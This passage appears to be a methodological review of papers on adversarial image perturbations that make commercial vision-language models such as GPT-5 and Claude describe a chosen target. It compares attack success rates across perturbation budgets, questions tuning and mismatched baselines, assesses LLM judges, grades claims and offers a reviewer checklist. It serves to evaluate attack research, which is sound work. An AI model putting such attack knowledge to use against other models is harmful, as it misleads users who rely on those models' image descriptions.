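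On Gemini, VISTA-Victim's two-keyword rate falls from 32% to 29% as the perturbation budget ε doubles from 8 to 16, while M-Attack's rises from 18% to 55%. The 3-point drop may be chance, but a rate that doesn't rise with ε is a reason to check the result.

Tuning may have helped VISTA at the large budget, ε = 16. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose one of its internal settings by trying seven values on the three commercial victims. Success on GPT-5 ranged from about 57% to 97%, and the paper's headline result is the 97%. They point out that they use the same settings for every victim, but they picked those settings by looking at the victims' results. The paper describes no similar search for the rival attacks, and no retuning of any attack at ε = 4 or 8. Keeping the settings chosen for ε = 16 may have lowered VISTA's success at those smaller budgets.

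### Baselines that don't match

Comparing papers can expose problems that no single paper shows. Yuan and colleagues also ran M-Attack and FOA-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at ε = 16, with 300 steps, source pictures from the same collection and GPT-4o as the judge. Their results are very different:

| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ε = 16 | Pairs | Judge's threshold | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
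| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 100 | 0.3 | 9% | 20% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 42.1% | 49.2% |

The stricter threshold should have produced lower rates, but Yuan and colleagues got much higher ones. Chance can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the 9% result ends at 16%. The surrogates may differ, the vendor may have changed the model, or one team's copy of the attacks may not have worked properly.

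VISTA's most impressive result, its 50-point lead over FOA-Attack, depends on which figures are right and needs an independent test. At a threshold of 0.5, VISTA-Victim's success rate on this model falls from 70% to 31%, below both rates that Yuan and colleagues measured for the older attacks. The two sets of measurements used different pictures, so this doesn't prove that VISTA is worse.

Yuan and colleagues' comparison is also uneven. They ran M-Attack-V2 without the extra target pictures it normally retrieves, so that every attack would aim at a single picture. The rule is reasonable and they disclose it, but Zhao and colleagues found that those extra pictures were one of the two main sources of M-Attack-V2's improvement. FRA-Attack's lead is therefore over a weakened version of M-Attack-V2.

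They also say that FRA-Attack beats the earlier methods at every budget, by a margin that grows with ε. FRA-Attack succeeds only 4% of the time at ε = 4, so its lead there can't be more than 4 percentage points.

### How far to trust the judge

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked their judge against three human annotators, who rated 300 responses to VISTA-Proxy's pictures without knowing the judge's verdicts. By majority vote, the annotators counted 233 successes, while the judge counted 238. They agreed on 281 of the 300 responses, so the judge accepted 12 that the annotators rejected and rejected 7 that they accepted.

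These errors nearly cancel, so the overall rate is only 1.7 points too high. They may not cancel at a small budget, where there are few real successes for the judge to miss and many failures for it to accept by mistake. AttackVLM scores only 0% to 4% on the same victims, which suggests that the judge rarely accepts clear failures. The risk is that it accepts captions that only slightly match the target, which a weak perturbation might well produce. The human check covered only one attack at ε = 16, so it doesn't show whether the errors also cancel at smaller budgets.

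The threshold affects the success rate far more than the wording of the question to the victim model. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 cut VISTA-Victim's success rate on GPT-5 from 97% to 69%, while four versions of "describe this image" changed VISTA-Proxy's by at most 3 points on any model. The paper reports the threshold's effect only for VISTA-Victim, so readers can't tell whether competing methods would lose as much.

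Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as both the judge and a victim. If a model rates captions in its own style more highly, Sol's success rates could be slightly too high compared with those of other victims. This would affect all attacks on Sol similarly, so it matters more for comparing victims than for comparing attacks. They also tested replacing the human-written keywords with ones written by GPT-6 Astra. Depending on the threshold, 87% to 93% of individual decisions stayed the same, but some overall rates changed by as much as 9 points.

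Even which model was attacked can be uncertain. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 of VISTA-Proxy's pictures through the vendors' ordinary websites. Their paper names the model on the website as GPT-5, but one of its example responses is labelled GPT-5.5. They report 92% success through the websites, compared with an average of 79% through the programming interfaces, but the two figures aren't comparable because they selected the 100 pictures.

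### Grading the claims

"Supported" here means the published results back the claim under reasonably equal conditions. "Partly supported" means they back it only for some target models, perturbation budgets or competing attacks.

| Claim about budgets | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 beats M-Attack at ε = 4, 8 and 16 | Supported | It leads on all five victims at each budget, and 1,000 pairs confirm the lead at 16. |
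| M-Attack-V2 is the strongest attack at every budget | Partly supported | FOA-Attack and MPCAttack are missing at 4 and 8. |
| M-Attack-V2's lead is largest at ε = 8 | Partly supported | It fails on Grok, and on Astra it depends on which run is used. |
| VISTA-Victim is best on GPT-5 at small budgets | Partly supported | The lead is clear at 8 but not at 4, and only VISTA-Victim queries the victim. |
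| VISTA-Victim's advantage on Claude needs a large budget | Partly supported | The pattern is clear, but another team's results for the rival attacks are far higher. |
| VISTA works at small budgets without querying the victim | Untested | VISTA-Proxy has results only at 16. |
| FRA-Attack beats earlier attacks at every budget | Partly supported | Any lead at 4 is tiny, and M-Attack-V2 ran without one of its main parts. |

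### A checklist for reviewers

1. Does the budget table include the strongest rival from the main results, or only weaker ones?
2. For each victim, which budgets are clear of the floor and the ceiling? Ignore ties at the others.
3. Does the budget factor grow as ε shrinks? If not, the attack may be better overall, but it has no special tolerance of tight budgets.
4. Do results that appear more than once in the paper agree? If they differ by ten points, treat smaller gaps as ties.
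5. Did every attack have the same surrogates and the same number of queries to the victim, with all its parts switched on?
6. Which models and which budget did the authors use for tuning, and did the rivals get as many trials?
7. Do the rivals' scores match those in other papers on the same model?
8. Does the ranking survive a stricter threshold and a second measure, such as keywords?
9. Did people check the judge at the small budget as well as the large one?
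10. Does the paper give the exact model versions, the test dates, the sampling settings and a result for every picture?
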